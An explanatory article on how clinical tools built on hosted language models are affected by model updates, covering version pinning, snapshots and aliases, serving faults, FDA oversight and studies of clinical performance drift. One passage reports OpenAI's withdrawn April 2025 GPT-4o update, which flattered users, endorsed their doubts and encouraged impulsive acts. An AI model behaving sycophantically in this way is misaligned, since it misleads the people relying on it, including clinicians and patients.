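# Version pinning and change notification for AI models used in clinical care

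## How a clinical tool comes to depend on another company's model

Version pinning means configuring software to call one named version of an AI model and nothing newer. Change notification means that a supplier tells its users that a model has changed or will change, and how. Both matter in clinical care because many clinical tools now run on a large language model, a program trained on huge amounts of text to produce text. The company that sells the clinical tool usually did not train that model and does not run it.

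Kellogg, Ye and colleagues point out in *Large language models require a new form of oversight* (2025) that such models can draft notes from a recorded consultation, answer clinical questions and translate instructions for patients, although nobody trained them specifically for clinical work. They are foundation models, large general-purpose models on which many different products run. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, said in a briefing for its advisers, *Total Product Lifecycle Considerations for Generative AI-Enabled Devices* (2024), that developers typically do not create a foundation model for any single product and generally do not intend it as a medical device. Other companies adapt it into products, some of which are medical devices.

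In a hypothetical example, a hospital buys a tool that reads referral letters from family doctors and marks those whose patients need an urgent appointment. The tool's maker built it on a language model that another company hosts, which is an ordinary arrangement. Before selling the tool, the maker tested it on 1,000 letters that specialists had already sorted, and it got 900 right.

### Who can change what, and who finds out

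A family doctor writes to the hospital about a patient with a persistent cough, and the hospital's computer system passes the letter to the tool. The tool's software places the letter inside a prompt, the block of instructions and text that goes to the model. It may also add passages from the hospital's referral criteria. The software sends the prompt over the internet to a cloud platform, run by a company that rents out computing, where the model produces a reply. The tool's software converts the reply into a mark beside the patient's name. A consultant or booking clerk then works from the marked list, and the patient sees only the appointment date.

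The model provider is the company that trained the model, or that hosts it and sells access. The device manufacturer is the company legally responsible for the tool, if the tool counts as a medical device. Standalone software with its own medical purpose is called "software as a medical device". The hospital is the deployer. Each controls a different part of what happens to the letter.

| Party | What it can change | How it learns of a change higher up the chain |
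|---|---|---|
| Model provider | The model's weights (the numbers that training sets), its refusal rules, the form of its answers | It makes the change itself |
| Cloud platform | Which model versions it offers; filters on text going in and out | From the model provider |
| Device manufacturer | The prompt, the settings, the retrieval of documents, the checks on the output, the choice of model | From a notice, if a supplier sends one, or from its own tests |
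| Deployer | Which letters go in, the referral criteria, who acts on the marks | From the manufacturer, if the manufacturer knows |
| Clinician | Whether to follow a mark or overrule it | From results that look odd |
| Patient | Nothing | Usually never |

Some changes at the top of that table cause harm without making the model's answers worse. In *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026), a summary of recent FDA thinking, the law firm Hall Render lists refusal behaviour, content policies and output formatting among the things a third-party model can influence. If the old model wrote "URGENT" on a line by itself and the new one writes "Priority: urgent", the referral tool's software may not recognise the label. The letter then goes into the routine pile, even though the model classed it correctly.

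Kellogg and colleagues note that healthcare institutions may not know when a vendor has updated a model's weights, and sometimes cannot easily learn which model they have. In December 2025 the FDA cleared UpDoc, prescription software that helps adults with type 2 diabetes follow an insulin plan. The FDA's review describes a web portal for clinicians, a phone app for patients, and a cloud application with one service for conversation and another for clinical logic. Innolitics' *First FDA-Cleared AI Agent and LLM Enabled Device Confirmed* (2026), an analysis by a consultancy that guides device companies through FDA clearance, reviews the public information about UpDoc's underlying models. The public FDA record does not name a foundation model, version or prompt. In January 2024 the trade press reported that UpDoc's technology used OpenAI's GPT-4, through Microsoft's Azure cloud, along with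 several Google models. Because that report came almost two years before the clearance, it is weak evidence about which models the cleared product uses.

UpDoc's design limits what a changed model could do. The software computes insulin instructions from parameters that the clinician sets, so the language model should not be inventing doses. According to Innolitics, the main danger in such a design is that the model may fail to "extract and route the right facts". A model change could still affect the dose if it led the model to record a glucose reading incorrectly.

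### An algorithm in the box and a model on the line

Medical software has relied on other firms' code for decades. The FDA first issued guidance on the subject in 1999, and the current edition, *Off-The-Shelf Software Use in Medical Devices* (2023), addresses components such as operating systems and printer libraries. The agency recommends that a manufacturer record each component's version, release date and patch number. Ideally, the device also checks at every startup that all its software has the correct title, version and configuration. If something is wrong, it should warn the operator and shut down to a safe state.

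That check requires a copy of the model. An AI program that outlines tumours on a scan may include its algorithm in the installed software, and that file stays the same until somebody installs another. The FDA's November 2024 briefing defines a locked model in its glossary as one that always gives the same output for the same input and whose parameters cannot be updated. At that time, the agency had not yet authorised any AI device with an unlocked model.

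The referral tool sends a letter and the name of a model to the provider and gets text back. The provider can change the model's weights without changing its name, and the manufacturer has no file to inspect, so it cannot check for changes directly. Providers sell access to snapshots, which are dated versions they say they will not replace, and to aliases, which are names they can redirect to newer versions. In practice, a snapshot may stay unchanged for months or longer, but the manufacturer depends on the provider to keep its promise and to continue offering that snapshot.

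### What 900 out of 1,000 is evidence of

Validation means showing with evidence that a tool does its intended job for its intended users and patients. For the referral tool, that evidence is the test on 1,000 letters. The result applies only to the exact combination of model version, prompt, settings and retrieved criteria used in the test.

Each of those can change the result. Slightly rewording a request can make a generative model answer differently, as the FDA warned in 2024, so even tidying up the prompt alters the tool. Settings include the temperature, which controls how much randomness goes into choosing each next word. The model also works from the documents retrieved and sent with the letter, so if the hospital rewrites its criteria for chest referrals, the same model receives different instructions. The FDA's guidance on off-the-shelf (OTS) software, written long before language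 models, includes a question for manufacturers that applies here: "For what configuration will the OTS software be validated?"

So test scores for the model alone do not show how well the tool performs. The FDA takes this view in an August 2026 discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. According to the law firm Covington's summary, *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the agency said that the manufacturer must evaluate the finished device. Even if a provider truthfully announces that its new model does better on medical exam questions, the hospital still does not know whether its 900 has become 930 or 860.

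A test result is also specific to the population tested. *A primer on evaluation methods for large language models in healthcare* (McKinney, Vu and colleagues, 2026) advises testing at sites other than the one where developers built the system. It also advises reporting results separately by age group, sex, race and ethnicity, since an overall average can hide a group for whom the tool does badly. It suggests using consecutive real cases, which include the ambiguous patients that a hand-picked test set tends to leave out. If all 1,000 letters came from city practices that write long, well-organised letters, the test is weak evidence of how the tool will handle a two-line letter from a rural doctor.

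A score of 900 also doesn't show what kind of mistakes the tool makes. If only 100 of the 1,000 letters were urgent, a tool that marked every letter as routine would score 900 too, but it would miss every patient who needed to be seen quickly. McKinney and colleagues likewise warn that if a condition appears in 5% of notes, a model that always answers "negative" is 95% accurate and useless. So a proper validation reports sensitivity (the share of urgent letters that the tool marks) separately from specificity (the share of routine letters that it leaves alone). This matters when a model changes, because the new version could score exactly 900 again while raising fewer false alarms and missing more cancers.

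### Who answers for the tool

A manufacturer that uses off-the-shelf software "generally gives up software life cycle control", as the FDA's guidance puts it, but remains responsible for the device's safety and performance. In 2024 the agency described a similar loss of control over foundation models. The central difficulty with hosted models in medicine is that the company that changes the model is usually not the one responsible for the tool.

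Clinical tools have long depended on other companies' operating systems too, but changes to a language model affect them differently. A security patch to an operating system can crash the referral tool, though it is unlikely to alter which patients look urgent. The language model does the sorting, so when it changes, the device's clinical function changes with it, and the tool may go on running without an error message.

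The manufacturer is also poorly placed to judge a change to the model. The FDA accepts that device makers may struggle to get details of a foundation model's architecture, training methods and data. The provider sells one general model to customers in many industries and has probably never seen a referral letter from this hospital. It could release an update that improves the model for nearly everybody but makes it worse for this hospital, and have no means of noticing. Judging whether a change is safe requires both the provider's knowledge that something changed and the manufacturer's knowledge of what the tool is for.

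Regulators have noticed this gap but have not yet closed it. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), another law firm's account of the August paper, lists the sources of change the FDA is considering: the manufacturer's own updates and retraining, the ongoing evolution of a model, and updates by a third-party model developer. The FDA asked the public how manufacturers should detect third-party updates, and Covington mentions contracts and technical controls as mechanisms under discussion. The agency also raised the use of predetermined change control plans, which list in advance the changes a manufacturer may make without a new application. The FDA states that the paper is for discussion only and is neither draft nor final guidance.

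Vaidya (2026) reports in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* that groups representing doctors and hospitals lobbied the FDA in response to the paper. They want technology companies to be responsible for the safety and performance of these devices because the makers are best equipped to evaluate them. This is reasonable, since a consultant reading a marked list can see even less of the model than the manufacturer can. But the manufacturer would still be responsible for a component that another company can change.

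### Model change, population drift and run-to-run variation

If the hospital's consultants begin to find urgent letters in the routine pile more often in March, they may suspect that the model has changed, but two other events would look much the same from the clinic.

Population drift is a change in the patients or the practice around the tool while the model stays the same. For example, a new clinic starts referring older and sicker patients, or family doctors begin to use software that makes every letter long and uniform. In the FDA's glossary, "data drift" means a shift over time in the inputs that a deployed model receives. A change in practice can also change which answer is correct. If the hospital widens its definition of urgent in February, a letter that was correctly marked routine in January may need to be marked urgent in March, though neither the letter nor the model has changed.

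It is debatable how much drift threatens such a tool. Hospitals learned to expect drift from older machine-learning models, such as sepsis predictors, that were trained for a single task on data from a defined group of patients. Kellogg and colleagues hold that these models always degrade because patient populations inevitably diverge from the training data. They argue that nobody can assume the same of a general language model, because it wasn't trained on a particular patient population. They do expect it to behave differently across populations, in ways that are hard to predict. Their argument is conceptual and based on how developers train the models, so a hospital would be unwise to stop checking because of it.

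Run-to-run variation can also look like a model change. A language model usually picks its words partly by chance, so the same version can mark a borderline letter urgent on one run and routine on the next. A second run of the referral tool on the same 1,000 letters might score 893 or 906 even though nothing has changed. McKinney and colleagues treat this variation separately from a model's stability over time. To manage run-to-run variation, they recommend running each case repeatedly, keeping the temperature fixed and, where the provider allows it, fixing the random seed, the number that starts the chance process. To guard against change over time, they recommend specifying a locked version and testing again later. They also warn that text from earlier in a session can influence later answers, so a test should send each case as a fresh request.

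The old test letters help to tell the events apart, provided that the manufacturer has kept them. Running them several times on one day shows how much the score varies when nothing has changed. If a run in March falls well outside that range, with the prompt, settings and retrieved documents unchanged, the likely cause is the model or the platform that serves it. If the old letters score as they always did but recent ones score worse, the likely cause is a change in the patients, the letters or the hospital's own criteria. The hospital needs to know the cause before it acts, because going back to an earlier model won't help if the patients have changed.

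## What a model version is and what pinning fixes

A manufacturer can go back to an earlier model only if the provider still serves it under a separate name. Every request from the referral tool includes a model name, and what that name refers to determines whether the tool switches models when the provider releases a new one.

### Snapshot, alias and pin

Suppose the manufacturer tested the tool in March on the provider's then-current model, and the provider releases a better model in June. The provider accepts two model names, a snapshot name dated March and an alias ending in "latest".

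If the tool calls the alias, the hospital's letters go to the June model from the day the provider points the alias to it. The manufacturer has not changed its code, but its result of 900 out of 1,000 came from the March model, which no longer processes those letters. If the manufacturer has pinned the tool to the snapshot, the letters keep going to the March model. The manufacturer can then run its test letters through the June model and switch when the results are good enough. Once the provider retires the March model, requests to it fail and the tool stops working until the manufacturer chooses another model name.

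Some aliases switch models often. OpenAI updated `chat-latest`, a name that follows the model in ChatGPT, four times between late June and late November 2026, according to its *Changelog*. OpenAI recommends other models for finished products. Google moves its "latest" names with every new release and gives two weeks' notice by email. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026), a study of what providers disclose after launch, found ten documented releases under the name `deepseek-chat` in nineteen months.

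A model's name doesn't reliably show whether it is an alias or a fixed snapshot. Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning* explains that `claude-sonnet-4-5` is an alias, while `claude-sonnet-4-6` is a snapshot, because the company stopped putting dates in snapshot names between the two versions. Abraham and Bucknall describe the newer names inconsistently, giving `claude-sonnet-4-6` as an example of an alias in one passage and describing that generation's names as fixed in another. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the reference page for that model, describes snapshots as a way to "lock in a specific version", but the only name it lists is the undated `gpt-6-astra`. Google is less definite, saying that its stable models "usually don't change".

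All nine providers that Abraham and Bucknall examined offered model names that included some kind of version, but only five documented a snapshot that a customer could pin.

### The layers of a served model

A snapshot name refers mainly to a set of weights, but the version that scored 900 also included everything else between the referral letter and the reply.

| Layer | What it does with a referral letter | Does a snapshot name hold it still? |
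|---|---|---|
| Weights | Turn the text into a score for every possible next word | Yes, if the provider keeps its promise |
| Provider's hidden system prompt | Adds instructions that the manufacturer did not write | Not reliably |
| Safety filters | Check the letter and the reply, and may block either | No |
| Routing | Picks the server, and sometimes the model, that answers | No |
| Sampling settings | Govern how the software picks a word from the scores | Only those that the manufacturer can set itself |
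| Numerical precision | Sets how coarsely the computer rounds the weights and sums | Providers rarely say |
| Hardware and batching | Determine the order of the arithmetic | No |
| Manufacturer's prompt and retrieved documents | Tell the model what counts as urgent | No, but the manufacturer can freeze them |

Anthropic promises not to update the weights or configuration behind an existing model name. It is unusually clear that the request router, safety classifiers and sampling logic can still change, and that these changes occasionally make a small difference to the model's behaviour. It tells customers that if a stable model starts to behave unexpectedly, an infrastructure update is the most likely cause.

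Fixing a fault in a model can make earlier validation results out of date. On 25 September 2026, three days after releasing GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, OpenAI fixed a fault in how it encoded images for them, without changing the models' names. It announced the fix and advised customers who send images to rerun their evaluations. Many referral letters reach hospitals as scans, so a manufacturer that had tested a tool built on either model with scanned letters on 24 September would have tested a system that changed the next day.

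**Hidden instructions.** A system prompt is a block of standing instructions that the model receives before the user's text. Manufacturers write their own, but the provider may add another. In August 2025 the software developer Simon Willison asked GPT-5 for the date through OpenAI's programming interface, without supplying one, and got the right answer. In *GPT-5 has a hidden system prompt*, Willison (2025) reported that adding his own system prompt did not remove the hidden one. A contributor to the OpenAI developer forum thread *OpenAI injecting a date into the prompt breaks evaluations* later posted what appeared to be a different hidden prompt for GPT-5.2, with instructions on tone and length. OpenAI has not confirmed that text, and neither test covers its current models. But a hidden date alone could change the referral tool's test results. If a test letter mentions a cough "since March"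 and the test is repeated a year later, a model given the current date may add a year to the cough's duration.

**Filters and routing.** Providers have good reason not to freeze their safety filters, which they change in response to new attacks. OpenAI describes the safeguards around its GPT-5.6 models as continuously evolving. The cloud platform can add its own filters. Abraham and Bucknall found that Microsoft's Azure applies content filters by default that OpenAI's own service lacks. A filter can also change which model answers. Willison's *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* quotes a passage from Anthropic's safety report on Claude Fable 5 which implies that some flagged requests about biology or chemistry go to a different model. A letter about a laboratory worker exposed to a pathogen might set off such a filter.

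**Settings and precision.** A manufacturer can protect itself against changed defaults by sending every setting explicitly, where the provider allows it. OpenAI, for example, does not let customers set the temperature on GPT-6 Astra. Precision is harder to control. Hosts often store weights in a coarser numerical format (quantisation) to make the model cheaper to run. Of the seven hosting services in Abraham and Bucknall's sample, only Together AI disclosed the format for each model.

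Small edits to the prompt a manufacturer adds on top of a model can do measurable harm. In April 2026 Anthropic added a line to the system prompt of Claude Code, its programming tool, telling the model to keep final answers to 100 words unless the task needed more. Weeks of internal testing had found no problem. A broader set of tests later showed a 3% drop on one evaluation for two models, according to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, and the company removed the line four days after adding it. Customers who called the same models directly were unaffected because the fault was in Claude Code's system prompt.

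Some new products bundle several layers under one name. In November 2026 OpenAI released healthcare configurations of four models. Each combines a model with software designed for clinical questions and uses a dedicated index of medical sources for web searches. The announcement gives no version for the software or the index. A medical index has to include new papers to be useful, and each addition can change an answer.

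### Why the same letter can get two answers

At temperature zero, the software always picks the next word with the highest score, so the choice isn't random. Answers can still differ because the scores can vary slightly between runs.

The variation comes from rounding. A computer keeps only a limited number of digits, so the order in which it adds numbers can affect the total. For example, a machine that keeps four digits can get two different totals when it adds 1,000, 0.4 and 0.4. If it starts with 1,000, it rounds back to 1,000 after adding each 0.4. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and the total rounds to 1,001. A language model performs billions of such operations for every word.

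The order depends on the type of chip and on the batch, the group of requests that a server processes together. The software may divide the arithmetic differently for a batch of four than for a batch of forty, and the batch size depends on how many other customers are sending requests at that moment. For most letters this makes no difference, but when "urgent" and "routine" have almost equal scores, a rounding difference can change which one scores higher. If the model writes out its reasoning before it answers, one changed word early on can also change the rest. So results tend to be unstable for borderline letters, where a second opinion would be most useful.

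Fixing the random seed does not solve this, because the seed controls only the random part of the choice. Microsoft warns Azure customers that a seed does not guarantee identical output. OpenAI warns that output can differ even when the seed, the settings and the code identifying its serving configuration all match. The seed may also be unavailable. Users in a forum thread titled *Is the seed parameter getting deprecated?* reported that OpenAI had deprecated it in one interface and left it out of the newer one.

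Clinicians can see the combined effect of chance and rounding. Landon, Savage and colleagues (2025) put four difficult questions about hospital inpatients to six AI models, five times each. According to Penn LDI, a health research institute, the models often gave different recommendations for the same prompt. The study used commercial tools as clinicians would find them, so it cannot show how much of the inconsistency would remain at temperature zero.

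### Anthropic's serving faults, August and September 2025

In April 2024 some users complained that Claude 3 had become worse since its launch. Jason Clinton of Anthropic replied that every server loaded the same unchanging model file and ran the same software. He wrote, "We don't see anywhere where drift could happen" (quoted in Willison, 2024), but sixteen months later Anthropic found three places where it could.

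InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) summarises the company's report. One fault sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to the wrong servers, affecting 16% of that model's requests in the worst hour, on 31 August. A second fault, a misconfiguration of Google-designed chips, corrupted the output of three models for between a few days and just over a week. The third, a hidden error in the compiler that translates code into instructions for the chip, affected Claude Haiku 3.5 for almost two weeks. An unofficial summary of Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) adds that the second fault sometimes put Thai or Chinese characters into English replies, and that the third could drop the highest-scoring word from consideration, depending partly on batch size.

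Pinning a dated snapshot would not have prevented any of these faults, because a pin fixes the model's weights and the faults arose in the systems that serve them. Switching to an older model would not necessarily have avoided them either, since Anthropic's public incident record, *Model output quality* (2025), lists Claude Opus 3 among the affected models. The record dates the routing fault from 5 August to 4 September. Anthropic's own evaluations missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes.

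Using the same snapshot through another platform would have helped more. According to the unofficial summary, the routing fault peaked at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon's cloud platform and at less than 0.0004% on Google's, and the other two faults affected neither. A few weeks later Anthropic described snapshots with the same date as identical across all platforms, which may well have been true of the weights throughout. A manufacturer that had already tested the referral tool on two platforms could have switched to the less affected one to generate its letters. It would need to test each platform separately, since their filters may differ.

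### OpenAI's withdrawn update, April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI rolled out an updated GPT-4o to users of ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive acts. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) tentatively attributes this to a combination of changes, including a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The update had looked good in OpenAI's standard evaluations and in a trial with a small number of users. Some expert testers had felt that something was slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway. The company did not announce the update in advance because it expected the effect to be subtle.

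The problem was clear by Sunday 27 April, and OpenAI changed the system prompt that night to reduce the behaviour. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. In less than a week, a user could have used the old model, the new one, the new one with a different system prompt, and the old one again, all under the name GPT-4o.

Here, pinning to older weights would very probably have worked. Developers could choose dated versions of GPT-4o. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues, 2026) lists three, all from 2024. Software that called one of them should have kept receiving the older weights. That would have mattered for a tool like the referral reader, since a model inclined to agree might accept a family doctor's remark that the cough is "probably nothing" and mark the letter routine. A doctor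 who typed the same question into ChatGPT could not choose a dated version.

### Stronger forms of pinning

With an ordinary pin, the customer has to trust the provider to keep serving the same model. Abraham and Bucknall found no model provider that let outsiders check that the model answering a request was the one described in its published safety tests. Replicate, a hosting service, comes closer by naming each deployment with a hash, a short code computed from the files that changes if a file changes. The customer still has to trust Replicate to run the files that the hash identifies.

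**Reserved capacity** means paying for computing power that the provider sets aside for one customer. Its main benefit is that the pinned version can stay available longer. OpenAI says developers may in some cases be able to buy dedicated capacity and keep using a model after its shutdown date. It refers them to its sales team, so a small manufacturer cannot count on getting such a deal or know the price beforehand. The customer also pays for the capacity when no letters are arriving. The provider can still change the filters and the serving software unless the contract covers them.

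**A private deployment** gives one customer a separate copy of the whole serving system, in its own cloud account or its own building. This can keep the routing, filters and software unchanged if the customer controls when updates are installed. The customer then takes on work that the provider used to do, including installing security patches. A patch to the serving software can change the model's arithmetic, so the manufacturer should rerun its test letters after each one.

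**Open weights** are model files that anyone can download. If the manufacturer or the hospital keeps a copy and runs it on its own machines, the version is "fixed by definition", as Michaelov and colleagues put it, and no provider can withdraw it. The tool can also compute the file's hash each morning and stop if it has changed, which restores the startup check that the FDA recommends for off-the-shelf software. The operator can also see the scores behind each answer, which GPT-6 Astra does not provide, and could use them to pass borderline letters to a person.

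Michaelov and colleagues point out that quantisation, hardware and software versions affect the output of open models too, and they advise recording all of these along with the date and source of the download. An operator with its own machines can keep all three constant, and can even process letters one at a time to remove the effect of batching, though this is slower. An operator that rents an open model from a hosting company loses much of this control. Abraham and Bucknall note that one host, Groq, has automatically moved requests for older model names to newer models.

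Running a model in-house is expensive for a hospital that receives a few hundred letters a day. The hospital needs specialised chips, which will stand idle most of the time, and staff who can keep them running and secure. It also has to supply any safety filters itself. The best open-weight models were still some months behind the best hosted ones in late 2026. That gap may matter less for a pinned tool, because a hosted snapshot also falls behind while the manufacturer tests it and seeks clearance. Testing an older or weaker model on the 1,000 test letters would show whether it sorts referral letters well enough.

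## How clinical performance moves when the model changes

Newer models usually score higher than older ones on clinical tests, but the gain varies widely and some newer models do worse. A manufacturer that moves the referral tool from the March model to the June model should expect the tool's score of 900 to change, but cannot predict from the release notes whether it will rise or fall. The score can also rise while the tool gets worse for some patients.

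### GPT-4 between March and June 2023

*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023), the best-known comparison of two versions, is more than three years old. It tested the March and June 2023 snapshots of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 on the same tasks. GPT-4's accuracy on questions from the US medical licensing exam fell from 86.6% to 82.4%. Its accuracy at telling prime numbers from composite ones fell from 84% to 51%, while GPT-3.5's rose from 50% to 76%. According to Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*, OpenAI employees acknowledged in July 2023 that most measures had improved but "there may be some tasks where the performance gets worse".

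Some of the drops came from how the answers were formatted. The share of GPT-4's programs that ran as delivered fell from 52% in March to 10% in June, because the June version put formatting marks around the code. Once the researchers removed the extra text, 70% of the June programs passed their tests, compared with 52% of the March programs. GPT-4 also declined more opinion questions, answering 98% of them in March but 22% in June.

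In *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, Narayanan and Kapoor argued that the model's behaviour had changed but that there was no evidence it had lost capability. The first version of the paper they criticised had tested only prime numbers. When they tried composites, they found that the March GPT-4 nearly always guessed "prime" and the June one nearly always guessed "composite". The paper's later version includes 500 composites and still shows the fall to 51%, so the choice of numbers does not explain all of the fall. Narayanan and Kapoor also accepted that a change in behaviour can break a working product even if the model's ability is intact.

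### Newer versions on the same clinical task

**Radiology** has some of the clearest gains. *Evaluating large language models for automated TNM staging from PET-CT reports* tested whether models could work out a cancer's stage from a written scan report, based on the extent of the tumour, the lymph nodes involved and any distant spread. ChatGPT 3.5 was right 60% of the time, ChatGPT 4o 74% and ChatGPT 5 82%. Junior radiologists were right 77% of the time, which only ChatGPT 5 exceeded. In *Comparative Analysis of ChatGPT-4o and Gemini Advanced Performance on Diagnostic Radiology*, ChatGPT-4o answered 74 of 106 questions correctly on a radiology training exam, while an earlier team had recorded 62 for ChatGPT-4. This comparison is looser because the two teams worked at different times and may have put the questions differently.

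Other radiology results give less support for upgrading by default. In *GPT-4 vs. radiologists*, GPT-4 matched or beat the newer o1 at classifying tumours in the middle of the chest from imaging reports. *Benchmarking Open-Source Large Language Models for Breast Ultrasound Report Processing* covers open models from several release periods. Later models scored higher on average, but models from the same period differed so much that the researchers warn against treating a recent release date as a sign of clinical quality. They advise hospitals to freeze the model version and retest before any upgrade.

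**Exam scores** may also change little. Wang, Qin and Wu (2026), in *Performance stability despite iteration*, tested DeepSeek-V3.2 and ChatGPT-5.2 on 600 questions from the Chinese medical licensing exam and compared the results with those of DeepSeek-R1 and ChatGPT-4o. As their title indicates, they judged performance stable. The total score can stay stable even if many answers change, because gains and losses can cancel out.

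In **triage**, which model performs better can depend on the prompt. *A Practical Guide to the Utilization of ChatGPT in the Emergency Department* reviews early emergency medicine studies, which consistently found ChatGPT 4 more accurate than 3.5. *Patient Triage and Guidance in Emergency Departments Using Large Language Models* compared GPT-4-Turbo with the newer GPT-4o at calculating an early warning score, which rates how ill a patient is from measurements such as pulse and blood pressure. GPT-4o was more accurate and consistent at first. After the researchers improved the prompt, GPT-4-Turbo scored perfectly in all ten runs, while GPT-4o fell short of 100% in three. A manufacturer that has spent months fitting its prompt to the old model may also find that the new one does worse with it, and would have to rework the prompt for the new model before it could compare the two fairly.

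Coding, which assigns standard categories to hospital records, can change a great deal when the model changes. In *Measuring the sensitivity of LLM-based structured extraction to prompt, model, and schema*, Murin (2026) had two OpenAI models choose the main reason for admission from 47 categories for 1,500 hospital discharge summaries. Switching from GPT-5.4-nano to the larger GPT-5.4 changed the category on nearly half of the notes, whereas rewording the prompt changed it on about one in eight. These are two sizes of one model generation, so the result is only a rough guide to what an update would do. Murin had no reference answers and so cannot say which model was right more often, but the switch reduced the share of notes in vague catch-all categories from 44% to 26%. A hospital that made such a switch would see a sudden change in its admission statistics that did not reflect a change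 in its patients.

Evidence on medication is more limited. *Beyond GPT-4* (Nelson and Wright, 2026) discusses a test in which GPT-4 rewrote 20 British guidelines on injectable medicines to make them easier to read. At least one pharmacist found something missing in 30 of 153 subsections and a changed meaning in 18. Nelson and Wright expect newer systems to catch more of these errors, and they call for new tests. Until someone runs them, GPT-4's error counts are poor evidence for or against any model a manufacturer would choose in late 2026.

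The most recent figures come from *AusClinBench* (Epstein, 2026), a set of 142 questions on rules that Australian doctors must follow, such as who qualifies for a subsidised medicine and when a vaccine is due. Epstein, a general practitioner, tested older versions of several models in July 2026 and their successors in September, using the same service and prompts. The models answered from memory and could decline to answer.

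| Update | Right | Wrong without declining | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 to K3 | 61.8% to 78.1% | 23.5% to 20.4% | 14.7% to 1.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 to 5 | 72.8% to 83.2% | 25.0% to 16.1% | 2.2% to 0.7% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro to V4 Pro 0813 | 63.2% to 69.3% | 30.1% to 29.9% | 6.6% to 0.7% |
| Claude Fable 5 to 5.1 | 82.2% to 83.9% | 17.0% to 16.1% | 0.7% to 0.0% |
| Grok 4.5 to 4.6 | 77.2% to 76.6% | 19.1% to 19.0% | 3.7% to 4.4% |
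| Qwen 3.7 Max to 3.8 Max | 64.7% to 57.4% | 32.4% to 36.8% | 2.9% to 5.9% |

With so few questions, only Kimi's improvement is large enough that the two versions' margins of error don't overlap. Qwen's apparent decline could be chance. The third column matters more for safety, because a tool can pass a declined question to a person but cannot detect that a confident answer is wrong. DeepSeek's newer version scored 6 points higher on correct answers but was wrong just as often, because almost all of the gain came from declining fewer questions. If the referral tool sent declined letters to a booking clerk, that update would save the clerk some work but would not remove any wrong marks from the list.

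Epstein also asked every question a second time with the relevant rule included, which corrected about 89% of the wrong answers. A tool that retrieves the hospital's own criteria and sends them with each letter should therefore depend less on the knowledge built into a particular model version. However, Epstein supplied exactly the right clause, and a real search will sometimes retrieve the wrong one. One doctor wrote all the questions and answers, and nobody has yet reviewed them independently.

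### The same model name on different dates

Those comparisons are between models the user knows are different. A tool that calls an alias can also change without anyone at the hospital choosing a new version. A few research teams have repeated a test under the same model name to see whether the results change.

In *A large language model for clinical outcome adjudication from telephone follow-up interviews*, Shi, Wu and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-4 on three dates, using the same transcripts of 321 recordings from one hospital. The recordings were of phone calls to heart patients, or their families, a year after the patients joined a Chinese clinical trial. GPT-4 had to work out, among other things, whether the patient had died, gone into hospital or had surgery.

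| | September 2023 | January 2024 | April 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the experts' labels | 87.5% | 83.4% | 87.3% |
| Sensitivity | 96.1% | 94.7% | 91.7% |
| Specificity | 90.8% | 80.8% | 97.5% |

Between September 2023 and April 2025, the share of true events that GPT-4 missed more than doubled, from 3.9% to 8.3%. The share of false alarms rose from 9.2% to 19.2% in January 2024, then fell to 2.5% by April 2025. Overall agreement was about the same in September 2023 and April 2025, so checking it alone would not have revealed these changes. The final version is probably an improvement for a research team that checks every "yes" by hand, but the same shift would be dangerous in a tool that looks for urgent letters.

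The differences between dates were too large to be explained by chance. They were also larger than the effect of the prompt, since three different prompts changed GPT-4's agreement by only 1.6 points across the three hospitals whose recordings the team used. Shi and colleagues were promoting their own open-weight model, which they had trained on similar calls, and it reached 94.7% on the same recordings. Its lead over GPT-4 reflects that training, so it is not evidence about drift.

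Smaller studies also found both improvements and declines. In *Promise and pitfalls of AI chatbots in complex decision-making for thyroid nodules*, researchers gave chatbots 12 scenarios in April 2024 and again in March 2025. Gemini changed its answer in seven of them, Copilot in five and ChatGPT in four. Some new answers were closer to medical guidelines and others were further from them. Chatbots' answers vary from run to run, so updates may not explain all of these changes. In *Large language model processing capabilities of ChatGPT 4.0*, GPT-4o's treatment advice for cancer patients scored an average of 0.5 in August 2024 and 0.88 a year later under the same name. This shows that the advice changed, but the comparison used only four cases, far too few to estimate how often it improves. In *Swedish Medical LLM Benchmark*, the July and October 2024 releases of Claude 3.5 also scored differently.

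The sharpest dated change comes from materials science rather than clinical care. In *Probing Materials Knowledge in LLMs*, Venugopal, Mahjoubi and Olivetti (2026) asked GPT models over 18 months to predict the band gap, an electrical property, of the same set of compounds. GPT-4's typical error differed from its own average by at most 9%, GPT-3.5's by at most 19% and GPT-4o's by at most 43%. They trace the GPT-4o figure to 20 November 2024, when the model's error, which averaged 1.9 units, shifted by nearly half a unit in one day.

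Venugopal and colleagues call this an undocumented update, but the OpenAI page they cite for it lists a GPT-4o snapshot with that date. Most likely, their software called an alias that OpenAI redirected to the new snapshot. If so, pinning the version would have kept the old one. Performance on referral letters could change just as suddenly, but this result can't be used to predict by how much.

### Negative flips

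A negative flip is a case that the old version got right and the new version gets wrong. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) defines the negative flip rate as the share of the old version's correct answers that the new version gets wrong. An update can have a high negative flip rate and still raise average accuracy if it corrects more answers than it gets newly wrong.

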